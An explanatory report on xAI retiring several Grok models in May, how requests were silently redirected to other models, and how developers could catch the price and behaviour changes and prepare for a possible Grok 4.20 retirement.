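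The redirect for Grok Code Fast 1 may have changed after the model was retired. FlareCanary's *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15* reported that requests for the model went to Grok 4.3, but xAI's notice, last updated on 20 May, names Grok Build 0.1. SpaceXSI's release notes date Grok Build 0.1 to 19 May, four days after the retirement, so FlareCanary may have correctly described an earlier redirect.

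FlareCanary sells a service that warns companies about changes like these, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its main argument, that a redirect can do damage because nothing visibly breaks, is still sound. A company that records spending under the model name its program requested would keep calculating costs at the old price. A test pinned to one model would also start comparing results from two different models.

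Backup models are another weak point. If a program normally used Grok 4.3 and switched to Grok 4 Fast when Grok 4.3 failed, it would have had no working backup after 15 May, because both names then led to Grok 4.3. The program's settings would not have shown the change.

Developers could have detected the higher price before the invoice arrived, although FlareCanary says the invoice would be the first sign of it. Since 30 April, every xAI response had included the exact amount charged. A program that recorded this amount and alerted developers when the average cost per request jumped would have caught the change the same day.

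Oracle's cloud customers had more time. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives 15 August, three months after xAI retired Grok 4, as the date when they would lose access to the model. Losing access is more disruptive than a redirect, but customers are more likely to notice it.

### Grok 4.20 in December 2026

Grok 4.20 is still available nine months after its release, but xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast after less than six months. In September, *xAI models*, an independent tracker, listed all three variants as active. Google Cloud still offered the reasoning and non-reasoning variants on 4 December, and OpenRouter was still selling the multi-agent variant that month. SpaceXSI's release notes up to 2 November include no retirement date for any of them.

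The company has since given more notice for at least one model. On 2 September, it announced that it would retire an image model, `grok-imagine-image-quality`, two months later. That model had replaced one of the eight retired in May, so customers who had relied on the May redirect got a second new model within six months.

If the company retires Grok 4.20 in the same way, it will probably redirect requests to a newer Grok. That could work reasonably well for the reasoning variant. The non-reasoning variant would need a replacement that can turn reasoning off, which Grok 4.3 can do but the later flagships can't. The API has no newer version of the multi-agent variant, so a redirect might return a single agent's answer without an error. Developers who use that variant can prepare by testing their research questions on a newer single-agent model now and by checking the model name in every response.
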